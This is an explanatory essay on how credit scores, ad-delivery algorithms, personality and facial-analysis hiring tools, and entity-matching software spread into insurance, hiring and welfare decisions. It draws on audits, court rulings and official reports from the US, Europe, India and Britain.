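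Below that border, lenders began to use the score to set the price of a loan. They offered applicants with low scores more expensive loans instead of refusing them, and could pool those loans and sell them to investors. Setting a price requires calibrated scores, not just a good ranking. A Fair Isaac chart that Poon reproduced shows that the share of bad accounts at a given score rose from 2005 to 2007, as economic conditions worsened. Lenders who sold their loans also had less reason to look into anything about a borrower that the score didn't cover. Kiviat lists the scores' failure to predict how loans would perform as one of the causes of the collapse in mortgage lending.

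Bhide (2017) argues that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on FICO scores. If so, the scores' widespread use is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if lenders had chosen freely.

### The case for scoring

The alternative to a score was usually an interview. The historian Josh Lauer told Marketplace (2017) that a person who wanted a store account or a bank loan had to meet a credit manager, who tried to judge whether the applicant was trustworthy. In Webb-Orenstein's *Democratizing Credit* (2017), an interview about his book *Creditworthy*, Lauer said that these meetings left a great deal of room for discrimination and that scoring was fairer in that respect. Credit managers resisted scoring, and some compared it to gambling odds. But applicants also lost the chance to explain that they had fallen behind on payments after an illness or a lost job.

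Scoring also made decisions faster. In the early 1970s Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit-card application. The share of American households with a general-purpose card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998, although the deregulation of interest rates and other changes also contributed.

The most direct evidence on access to credit comes from mortgages. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's automated system with human underwriters. The system predicted default more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. Freddie Mac supplied the data and had an interest in the result, and its system used much more than a FICO score. The comparison is still good evidence that a statistical method can widen access without simply accepting more risk.

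Race still affected lending after lenders adopted scoring. In one points system of the early 1970s, a white applicant got 7 points, a Hispanic applicant 4 and a Black applicant none. Congress banned the use of race in the mid-1970s, but lenders could still use facts correlated with it, such as postcode. In 2007, 52% of Black Americans and 30% of Hispanic Americans had scores in the lowest fifth, compared with 16% of white Americans. These gaps may reflect real differences in repayment, which reflect differences in wealth, job security and the loans people are offered. A score can predict default accurately and still pass these disadvantages on.

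Defenders of scoring reply that a lender has to think about groups of applicants. When the Bank of New York refused a Toys "R" Us card to Lawrence Lindsey, a governor of the Federal Reserve, its system had considered many factors, including recent enquiries to the credit bureau. American Banker's *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix* conceded that Lindsey would probably have paid, but argued that if one in ten similar applicants defaulted, most lenders would face staggering losses, even though each applicant would "probably" repay. This argument applies the threshold rule from the previous section but considers only the lender's losses, not the harm to applicants who are refused.

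### Scores for people without a credit history

About 26 million Americans have no file at the main credit bureaus, and another 19 million have files too thin or too old to score. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, a law review article, proposes that lenders presume such people creditworthy. The industry has instead looked for more data, some of it close to credit, such as records of rent, electricity and phone bills. In July 2025 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO that can take account of rent and utility payments. A record that a landlord or power company kept for billing then helps to decide on a mortgage, though the prediction is still about whether someone will pay a regular bill.

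By 2019, Kiviat reports, some lenders' models might also include data less directly related to borrowing: an applicant's university subject, the time of day of phone calls, how fast the person scrolled through the terms of service, and whether they filled in forms in capital letters. Upturn, a US research group, had judged in 2014 that the predictive value and fairness of such "fringe" data were unproven. A lender can test fairly quickly whether the data predicts repayment, but only among the applicants it accepts.

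Fair Isaac has also taken the method outside finance. In 2011 it launched a score that used information such as car ownership to predict whether patients would take their medicines as prescribed. Its chief executive said the problem was mathematically not all that different from banking. Selbst and colleagues trace the portability trap to this kind of reasoning.

### Car and home insurance

Insurers use credit data to predict claims, not whether customers will pay their premiums. Fair Isaac released a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995, and ChoicePoint, a data company, introduced a competing car score at about the same time. The developers built new models for insurers instead of reusing the lending score. To do this, they matched credit files from the start of a period with the claims that followed. Many of these models predict the loss ratio, which is the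 claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it receives.

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to study insurers' use of credit-based scores. For the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), five companies that together held 27% of the car insurance market supplied data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The agency divided drivers into ten equal groups by their ChoicePoint score and compared the groups' claims.

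For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on drivers in the lowest-scoring group as on those in the highest. After the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. The difference came mostly from low scorers making more claims, not larger ones. But the lowest-scoring group made only about 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars, so the score is much better suited to setting prices for groups than to identifying drivers who will crash.

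Black and Hispanic drivers were much more likely to have low scores. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%, and lowered it by 1.6% for white drivers and 4.9% for Asian drivers. The FTC then tested whether the scores worked only as a stand-in for race. When it added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%, and the scores also predicted claims within each minority group. The stand-in effect was therefore small, about one percentage point, but the scores were likely to raise what Black and Hispanic drivers paid by more than that. The FTC tried and failed to build a model that predicted as well with smaller gaps between groups.

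Nobody has established why credit history predicts car claims, and the FTC found too little evidence to choose between the proposed explanations. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that if no reason is required, insurers could price by any characteristic, even hair colour. This is a serious objection to the practice's fairness, but the link to claims is still real. Consumer groups also complained that the industry had selected the data. In a statement quoted by the Honolulu Advertiser, they compared this to studying the health effects of tobacco with data the tobacco industry had picked.

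The FTC partly checked its findings against ChoicePoint's separate database of claims from most large insurers, which showed a broadly similar pattern for the same year. In the following six months, the link was much weaker for collision claims and somewhat weaker for property damage claims. Because the check covered the same customers, it could not show whether the five companies' customers were typical.

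The 2007 study did not test home insurance. The FTC promised a second report for 2008, which *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a set of slides by FTC economist Leary (2007), lists as "still to come". Earlier research had also found a link between credit and home insurance losses. A MetLife actuary reported in 2000 that home insurance customers with the worst values on certain credit measures often had loss ratios more than 90% higher than those with the best. A few years later, Texas's insurance department found a similar pattern in data from three companies.

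### Hiring

Employers were buying credit information long before credit scores existed. The first American consumer bureaus, in the late nineteenth century, sold their files to shops, landlords and employers, and their agents asked about drinking and gambling as well as debts. In 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act listed employment among the permitted uses of a credit file. Developers had built a new model to predict insurance outcomes, but employers used the credit file as it was. Research on whether the file predicted anything about work came much later.

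Employers still receive the credit file and not a score. An employer looks down a list of accounts and late payments and forms an impression, so there is no stated target variable or fixed threshold for anyone to validate. Two employers may read the same file in opposite ways. The effect of an error in the file is also harder to trace than in lending, where someone can calculate how many points it took off the score. In a national survey by Demos, a US think tank, one in ten unemployed people said that an employer had turned them down because of poor credit. Applicants do not always know why they were rejected, so the true share could be higher or lower.

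In 2010 Eric Rosenberg, who represented the credit bureau TransUnion, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a statistical link between a person's credit report and their job performance or likelihood of committing fraud. Demos later told legislators that no social science evidence showed that any of the data in a credit report was relevant to employment.

There is little research on whether credit history predicts job performance, and the results are mixed. Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer found in 2012 that the credit histories of employees in financial services jobs did not predict their performance ratings or whether they were dismissed. In the same year, Jeremy Bernerth and three colleagues published a study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that compared employees' FICO scores with their supervisors' ratings. Higher scores were associated with better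 performance of assigned tasks and more helpfulness at work, but did not predict misconduct such as theft. Employers often defend credit checks as protection against theft and fraud, and the misconduct result does not support that defense. The study's positive results are also for credit scores, which employers do not see.

By 2013 ten states, including Oregon, Illinois and California, had restricted employers' use of credit reports. The National Consumer Law Center's *Mission Creep* (2022) repeats the usual criticisms that credit files contain too many errors, reflect racial and income differences, and have little to do with whether a person can do a job. These criticisms suggest that a ban would help the groups with the worst credit records.

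Bans on employer credit checks had mixed results. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, found that after a ban, employment rose in neighbourhoods with low average credit scores, but employers began to ask for more education and experience. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans made Black job-seekers less likely to find work. They attribute this to employers falling back on interviews and other methods that were less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones. They also found that Black workers hired after a ban were more likely to lose their jobs, which suggests that the credit files had contained some useful information. If so, employers had used it for over a century without knowing what it was or how much weight to give it.

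## How did advertising and sales tools come to judge job applicants?

Software built to sell products can affect a job search before a person applies, by deciding who sees the vacancy. A survey commissioned by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that 96% of Dutch employers advertise vacancies through social media or online recruitment platforms. Employers have also bought personality scores that vendors offer to sales teams, and video interview software that analyzes faces, as advertisers' software does.

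### How a platform decides who sees a vacancy

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks or applications. Each time someone in that audience opens the site, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads that could fill the space. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank the ads:

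total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta's models calculate this rate and usually set the bid for each user too.

Leaving aside the quality score, suppose an employer bids $10 per click on an ad for a warehouse job. The model predicts that 1.2% of one group of users will click and 0.8% of another, so showing the ad is worth 12 cents per user in the first group and 8 cents in the second. If the best rival ad is worth 10 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for the first group, and nobody in the second group sees it, although they would have clicked two thirds as often. In practice, rival ads vary in value, so the split is usually less extreme, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a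 large difference in who sees the ad.

Targeting ads at the people predicted to respond works well for selling shoes, because the seller wants cheap clicks or orders and the platform can count them within hours. But an employer wants applicants who can do the job, and a click is a poor measure of that. The platform also has no data on how people would have responded to an ad it never showed them, which is the selective labels problem. In this case, neither the employer nor the job-seeker knows that the platform has made a selection.

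### The first experiments

Researchers had already found that some ads reached lopsided audiences, but they could not tell whether the platform's algorithm was responsible. For example, rival advertisers might have been bidding more for women, or more men might have been online. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated these causes by running their own Facebook ads, which cost more than $8,500.

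Researchers ran Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job, including lumberjack and lawyer, and linked each ad to real vacancies. Each job had five versions of the ad, which showed a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman or no people. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition. If Facebook had ignored the ads' content, the ads would have reached similar mixes of people.

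Advertising and sales tools did not come to judge job applicants. In the most extreme cases, Facebook ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. Facebook does not report users' race, so the researchers inferred it using audiences they had built from public voter records.

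Ali and colleagues tested whether the difference arose only because Facebook was following users' early clicks on the ads. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible male pictures and about 45% men for the invisible female ones, much as it was for the visible versions. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and steering the ads before anyone had responded to them.

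Competition among advertisers also affected who saw an ad. Identical ads reached an audience that was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a field test in which Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker gave the same explanation. Their ads for careers in science and technology were meant to be gender-neutral but went mostly to men because women were more expensive to reach. A small employer may therefore reach fewer women just because its budget is low.

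Ali and colleagues' findings cover only the ads they ran, and they could not determine which features of an ad caused the skew. Employers have always chosen where to advertise, and a trade magazine may have mostly male readers. But Ali and colleagues argue that a woman can buy the magazine, and an employer who wants a broad readership can choose a newspaper that has one. On Facebook, an employer can ask for a broad audience and still not get it.

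### Could qualifications explain the skew?

Facebook could argue that lumberjack ads go to men because more men are qualified for the work, and US law lets employers consider genuine job qualifications. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this explanation by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies with different gender balances. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

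The researchers ran each pair three times, with a different audience each time, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the employer with the more male workforce reached a significantly larger share of men than the other ad. The Domino's ad, for example, reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth only just crossed the threshold, which could easily be chance.

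The LinkedIn result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than for the Facebook one. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers inferred it from users' counties, and they had no location for 31% to 44% of the views in the trials for which they gave a breakdown. Some of the samples were also small.

The skew also depended on the goal the employer chose. When the researchers asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible instead of finding likely applicants, the gap between paired ads narrowed, but it remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each type of job. An employer can reduce the skew by changing this setting, but cannot rely on that to remove it.

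Pairing the jobs controls for people's qualifications but not for their interest. Women may be more likely to click on the Instacart ad, in which case the platform's prediction is right. *Into the Unknown* notes that when groups click at different rates, forcing equal delivery makes an advertising system less effective, even if its predictions are perfect. This is the platforms' strongest defence, and it is a good one for shoe ads. With job ads, though, even accurate click predictions can stop qualified people from seeing a vacancy they would have applied for. The audits measured who saw the ads, but not how many people missed out on a job as a result.

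### The settlement with the US government

Platforms first responded to complaints about discrimination by restricting what advertisers could request. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. Ali and colleagues pointed out that these restrictions don't address delivery, in which the platform's algorithm selects who in the audience sees an ad. The restrictions may even give that algorithm more influence, because advertisers start with broader audiences and leave more of the selection to the platform.

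A 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice directly addressed ad delivery. It covered only housing ads, but Meta voluntarily extended the resulting system to job and credit ads. The system compares the people who have seen an ad with the *eligible audience*, the active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. If a group makes up a smaller share of viewers than of the eligible audience, the system changes the bids to win more auctions for its members.

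Under the settlement, the gap is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the ad's views and its share of views in the eligible audience. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views but men account for 60% of an ad's views, each group's share differs by 10 percentage points, so the gap is half of 20, or 10 points. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the gap within 10 points for gender in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

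Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet these targets without helping anyone. Suppose 600 men and 400 women have each seen an ad once. Meta could close the gap by showing the ad to 200 more women, by showing it a second time to 200 of the same women, or by showing it to 200 fewer men. Only the first would reach anyone new. The targets also count a small ad and a huge one equally, so Meta could meet them by mainly correcting small advertisers' ads.

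The researchers ran the same ads with and without the system. It reduced the gap but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. Splitting the ad's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the higher cost came from Meta's design rather than from reducing the gap itself. An outside company checks that Meta meets the targets, but Meta pays it and supplies the data, which do not include costs.

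### Rulings in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa. KVIA, an American television station, reported that ads for mechanics went mainly to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women. When Global Witness complained to British regulators, Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. That was the system's original purpose, but Facebook did not explain why job ads should be shown on the same basis.

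On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute accepted Global Witness's research as enough to create a presumption of discrimination. That put the burden of producing evidence on Meta, which has the data, and Meta failed to rebut the presumption. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found.

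Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the women's rights group that brought the Dutch case, described the hearing to Turkey's state news agency in October 2026 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Bannor said Meta had acknowledged that the algorithm used age, gender, location and interests. Some age groups had also seen certain ads more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

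France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The ombudsman's decisions are not binding, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), but when someone ignores a recommendation, it can issue a formal demand and then publish a special report naming them.

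### Personality scores for salespeople and recruiters

Humantic AI and Crystal, two American companies, have sold software that they claim can predict personality traits from a person's CV or LinkedIn profile. The software gives the person a score for each of several traits. A salesperson might use the scores to decide how to approach a customer, for example by writing a shorter email to someone blunt and impatient. Recruiters could use the same kind of scores to rank candidates. Crystal gave each candidate a "job fit" score and Humantic AI a "match score", both based on a comparison with an ideal personality that the employer could specify.

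If the software misjudges a customer, the salesperson sends an email in the wrong tone, but an employer using it to screen candidates may never read the application of someone it misjudges. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical employer that ranks applicants by their predicted "Steadiness" and discards all but the top 25.

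Both products reported scores for DiSC, a personality test that measures dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. But DiSC's maker says on its website that the scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI also gave scores for the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more, though psychologists still disagree about their value in hiring.

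The vendors published little evidence that their tools were accurate. Humantic AI claimed accuracy of 80% to 100%. Crystal claimed 80%, based on comparisons with "verified profiles" and on users' ratings. A user's rating may show that a profile sounds right, which is perhaps enough for a sales email, but it does not show that the person will do a job well.

Rhea and colleagues could not see inside either product, so they tested whether the same person got the same score when something irrelevant to the job changed. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, collected their CVs and LinkedIn profiles, and ran them through both products between November 2020 and September 2021. For each trait, they calculated the correlation between the rankings of students produced by two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A standard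 textbook on psychological testing calls 0.90 the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| CV replaced by LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same CV scored about a month later | identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
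| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

*Correlations between two sets of scores for the same people, from the lowest trait to the highest. Source: Rhea and colleagues.*

Crystal gave two students Steadiness scores of about 30 for their plain-text CVs and about 60 for the same CVs as PDFs. For two others, the PDF score was half the plain-text score. The median score for each trait barely changed between formats, so a company that checked only medians would have noticed nothing wrong.

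The results for a changed LinkedIn profile are the easiest to excuse, because people get new jobs and rewrite their profiles. The comparison between CVs and LinkedIn profiles is more damaging, because both described the same person at nearly the same time, and Crystal scored them on the same day. Humantic AI's figures for this comparison probably overstate its consistency, because 57 of the 84 CVs contained a LinkedIn link and the software seems to have taken information from the linked profile. Among the 27 students whose CVs had no link, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. An employer who received CVs from some candidates and LinkedIn profiles from others would have ranked them on scores that were not comparable.

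Humantic AI also connected email addresses to LinkedIn profiles and kept the connection. In one case, it linked a student's profile to the email address of someone the student had named as a reference. The researchers could change the score the software gave a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

### Why an unstable score cannot be valid

Psychologists usually treat a test score as a true value plus an error. If two versions of a test have equally large errors that are unrelated to each other, the correlation between the versions, r, equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true value. The correlation between a score and anything else, including job performance, cannot exceed the square root of r.

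Crystal's dominance scores from people's CVs and their LinkedIn profiles had a correlation of 0.23. The square root of that, 0.48, is the highest correlation the score could have with job performance, even if a person's true dominance completely determined how well they did the job. The real figure would be much lower, because no personality trait comes close to determining performance.

A score with a limit of 0.48 might still contain a little information. A sales team that uses it to word thousands of emails could benefit slightly on average. That average benefit does not help someone who loses an interview because of a file format, which is why the textbook standard is stricter for decisions about individuals. Stability is also only a first requirement, since a tool that gave everyone the same wrong score every time would meet it. Rhea and colleagues did not test whether any of the scores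 predicted job performance, and did not test the "job fit" and "match" scores at all.

A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed it and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the company's data and models. The audit tested the products as they were in 2020 and 2021, on a small group of similar students. The results are strong evidence that employers should not have relied on the scores then, but later versions need their own tests.

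### From viewers' faces to candidates' faces

Advertising research was an early market for software that reads facial expressions. Affectiva, a company founded by researchers from the MIT Media Lab, sold software that analysed video of people watching advertisements. Such software locates points on the face, like the corners of the mouth, and classifies their movements as expressions such as smiles or frowns, so an advertiser can see whether viewers smiled at a joke.

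An advertiser needs only the average reaction of many viewers. Suppose the software's reading of one face is typically wrong by 20 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors are random, the average for 400 viewers will typically be wrong by only about 1 point, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. An interview involves one candidate, so the full 20-point error remains. Averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole group, such as misreading older faces, so those remain in both settings.

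HireVue, a company in Utah, brought facial analysis into hiring. Candidates recorded answers to a standard set of questions, and the software assessed their suitability from their words, speech and facial expressions. HireVue had about 700 client companies, including Unilever and Hilton, according to a WIRED article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. HireVue's product and the advertising software shared a method, but that alone does not show that HireVue used a component built for advertisers.

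Inferring a feeling from a facial movement is also uncertain. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of the research in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They concluded that the way people express an emotion varies by person, situation and culture, and that one facial movement can express several emotions. Someone who scowls may be angry or just concentrating on a hard question. An employer then has to infer from the candidate's feeling how well that person would do the job.

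The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed without proof that its tools could measure candidates' "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". HireVue denied doing anything illegal.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company had stopped using the feature in March 2020, after internal research found that language analysis had improved and that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Fortune (2021) described the decision as partly a response to criticism. Both explanations may be true. HireVue's reason concerns only what facial analysis added to language analysis, so it doesn't establish whether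 facial analysis ever worked.

HireVue continued to analyse what candidates said. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told WIRED that inferring a person's ability from video, audio or text was far-fetched, and that the public had no way to check such claims. His first objection concerned the technology of the time, and vendors have since begun to use large language models to rank CVs, but his second applies however good the technology is. Rhea and colleagues mention a simple check by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who spoke only German or Chinese to an automated phone interviewer and still received a score for competence in English.

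### Compared with what?

Defenders of these tools can reply that human interviewers are poor judges too. Fortune cites the writer Malcolm Gladwell's argument that interviews are arbitrary and biased. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer makes up the questions along the way, so two candidates may be asked quite different ones, and the interviewer also reacts to their faces. An employer choosing between such interviews and software should compare the errors of both rather than reject the software merely because it makes some.

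But an unstructured interview is a weak benchmark, so a tool could beat it without being good. HireVue's product also made two changes at once, asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers automatically. Personnel psychologists have long found that standard questions make interviews better at predicting job performance, so if HireVue's clients made better hires, the questions alone might explain it. To find out what the software added, an employer would have to compare its scores with ratings by trained people who had heard the same answers, and see which better predicted the job performance of those hired.

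## How did fraud detection and customer matching come to decide on welfare?

Welfare agencies pay millions of people and employ too few inspectors to examine every claim. Several have adopted methods that banks use to recognise customers, or that officials once used only to choose which cases to review. Officials in Telangana, Britain and Australia then used these methods to stop payments or set debts. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France's family benefits agency used scores only to choose whom to investigate, though an investigation can also lead to someone losing a benefit.

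### Bank software and food cards in Telangana

A bank may hold several records of one customer, each with the name spelt differently. *Entity resolution* software estimates which records refer to the same person or household, so that the bank can merge them. Posidex Technologies, founded in Hyderabad, India, in 2003, sold such software to banks, insurers and lenders. siliconindia's *Posidex Technologies P Ltd* (2012) lists several uses for the software, including bringing together a bank's information on each customer, checking names against lists of suspect people, and finding customers who might buy another product.

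Some of these uses already affected credit. HDFC Bank's *Posidex Customer Dedupe*, a page for software developers, describes matching applicants with existing customers to help decide whether to lend to them. ICICI Bank used Posidex's software to catch people who had applied for a credit card before. According to PCQuest's *ICICI Bank : Posidex Dedupe*, the average rate of detected duplicates rose from 21% to 47%, with estimated savings of at least 225 million rupees a year. The article gave no rate of wrong matches, so the rise could reflect more accurate matching or looser matching.

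Companies also had staff to deal with doubtful cases. Posidex's *How a leading Life Insurance company is using entitymatch.com* (2021) describes an insurer that compared a policyholder's details with those of the bank account due to receive the money. If the match was too weak, an employee checked the details by hand, so a missed match took a little staff time. AutomationEdge's *One of India's Largest Banks achieves 99.98% NO-MATCH accuracy*, an advertisement for another company's software, mentions a bank where about 40 people looked through Posidex's results every day.

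In 2016 Posidex built Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases, for the Hyderabad police. The state of Telangana began using it for subsidised food the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. Posidex's clients in 2012 already included a food agency, the civil supplies department of Andhra Pradesh, the state from which Telangana separated in 2014.

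### How two records become one person

To qualify for subsidised food in Telangana, a family must have an income below a set limit and must not own a car, among other conditions. Officials therefore need to know whether a name on a food card and a name in the vehicle register belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes software that checks this in three steps. It first discards pairs of records that clearly do not match, which saves time. It then compares the remaining pairs on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and scores how likely each pair is to refer to the same person. Finally, it groups the records it has classified as matches into a single profile.

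Samagra Vedika's exact scoring is secret, but an invented example shows how it could work. Suppose the software scores each detail from 0 to 1, takes the average and treats anything above 0.8 as a match. The names "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" might score 0.8, and two addresses in the same part of Hyderabad might score 0.9. The average is 0.85, so the software merges the records. If the records also had different dates of birth, that detail would score 0 and the average would fall to 0.57, but some of the state's databases lack dates of birth, so the software can't always compare them.

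The risk of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100 million pairs of different people. A claimant whose details it compares with 2 million vehicle records would still have about a 2% chance of being recorded as the owner of someone else's car. Raising the threshold would reduce that risk, but the software would then miss more car owners whose names are spelt differently in the two databases.

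In 2016, the state cancelled Bismillah Bee's food card. In 2021, officials refused to renew it because the matching software, Samagra Vedika, had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. She traced the car's real owner through its registration number. Officials then admitted the mistake but refused her again, wrongly saying that her family earned too much. Officials could overrule the software, but only if they supplied reasons and evidence.

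### The court-ordered check

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. On 27 April 2022, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana*, 2022). The state received 491,899 applications for the check. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

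The investigation concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. This estimate is reasonable for families who applied and whose cases officials had finished, although some may have become eligible only after losing their card. It may not hold for the roughly 1.4 million other cancelled cards, whose holders may have died, moved away or never heard about the check. Samagra Vedika did not cause every cancellation, because the count starts two years before the state used it for food cards. The total is uncertain too, because Deccan Chronicle's *SM messages spark e-KYC panic* cites records of only 411,306 cancellations since Telangana was formed.

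The state said it had linked a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and had corrected most of these errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, said in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the software was up to 95% efficient at filtering out "spurious applications", compared with 84% earlier. These figures do not show how many of the rejected families were eligible. If most claimants are eligible, a small error rate across all claimants can still make a large share of the rejections wrong.

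Amnesty planned to measure the errors independently by running invented records through EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika was based, and checking which ones the software matched. It gave up after a year of work, mainly because access cost too much. In January 2024 the state was still using Samagra Vedika, this time to assess applications for new cards.

### Credit files and undeclared partners in Britain

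Credit reference agencies record financial links between people, such as a joint bank account, because one person's debts may affect whether the other can repay a loan. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used these links to check claims for tax credits, a benefit it paid to low-income families. People living with a partner had to claim as a couple, so a joint account held by someone who claimed to be single might point to an undeclared partner.

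In May 2014 HMRC hired Concentrix, a company, to find and correct wrong awards. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) describes the process. HMRC used its own statistical analysis to pick out claims that might be wrong. Concentrix compared these with credit reference data and other sources, then wrote to the claimants who still looked risky to ask for evidence. Claimants had 30 days to reply, after which Concentrix decided whether to change or stop the award. During the annual renewal of claims, claimants had to prove that their claims were correct.

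A joint account is fairly good evidence that two people share their finances, but a shared address is much weaker evidence that they are a couple. In testimony published by the UK Parliament, the claimant Sarah Broome recalled being told that her address was financially connected to a man whose name she had never heard. The Independent reported that Concentrix had accused thousands of people of being in a relationship with a parent or a previous tenant of their home. A lender's records could correctly link two people to one address without showing whether they were a couple, which was what HMRC wanted to know.

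| What happened to the claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Concentrix selected the claim for investigation | 948,000 |
| Claimant confirmed the details and nothing changed | 564,000 |
| Payments ended because the claimant did not renew | 94,000 |
| Concentrix changed or stopped the award | 108,000 |
| HMRC took the case back unfinished | 181,000 |
| Claimant asked for the decision to be reconsidered | 42,000 |
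| Claimant won the reconsideration | 35,000 |

*Claims handled from November 2014 to September 2016, with reconsiderations up to December 2016. Source: National Audit Office.*

Claimants had almost a third of all the decisions to change or stop an award overturned, and more than four fifths of those they challenged. These figures don't measure the error rate of the credit data, because they also cover claims about childcare costs and working hours. A reversal could also mean that a claimant had sent in evidence late. Many claimants had trouble reaching anyone to discuss their case. In one week of August 2016, Concentrix received 48,000 calls and left 19,000 unanswered.

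HMRC had run a pilot in 2013 with another company, Transactis, and found that only 70% of that company's decisions were accurate. The pilot covered claims about children and childcare but not undeclared partners, so it did not test whether a contractor could identify couples from financial records.

HMRC paid Concentrix a share of the money it saved, 3.9% at first and 11% from October 2015. Under the contract, the company was to earn nothing for a decision that a claimant successfully challenged. This gave it a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to reject challenges, because it handled the reconsiderations itself. But when the contract ended, HMRC let Concentrix keep £6.9 million in payments relating to overturned decisions.

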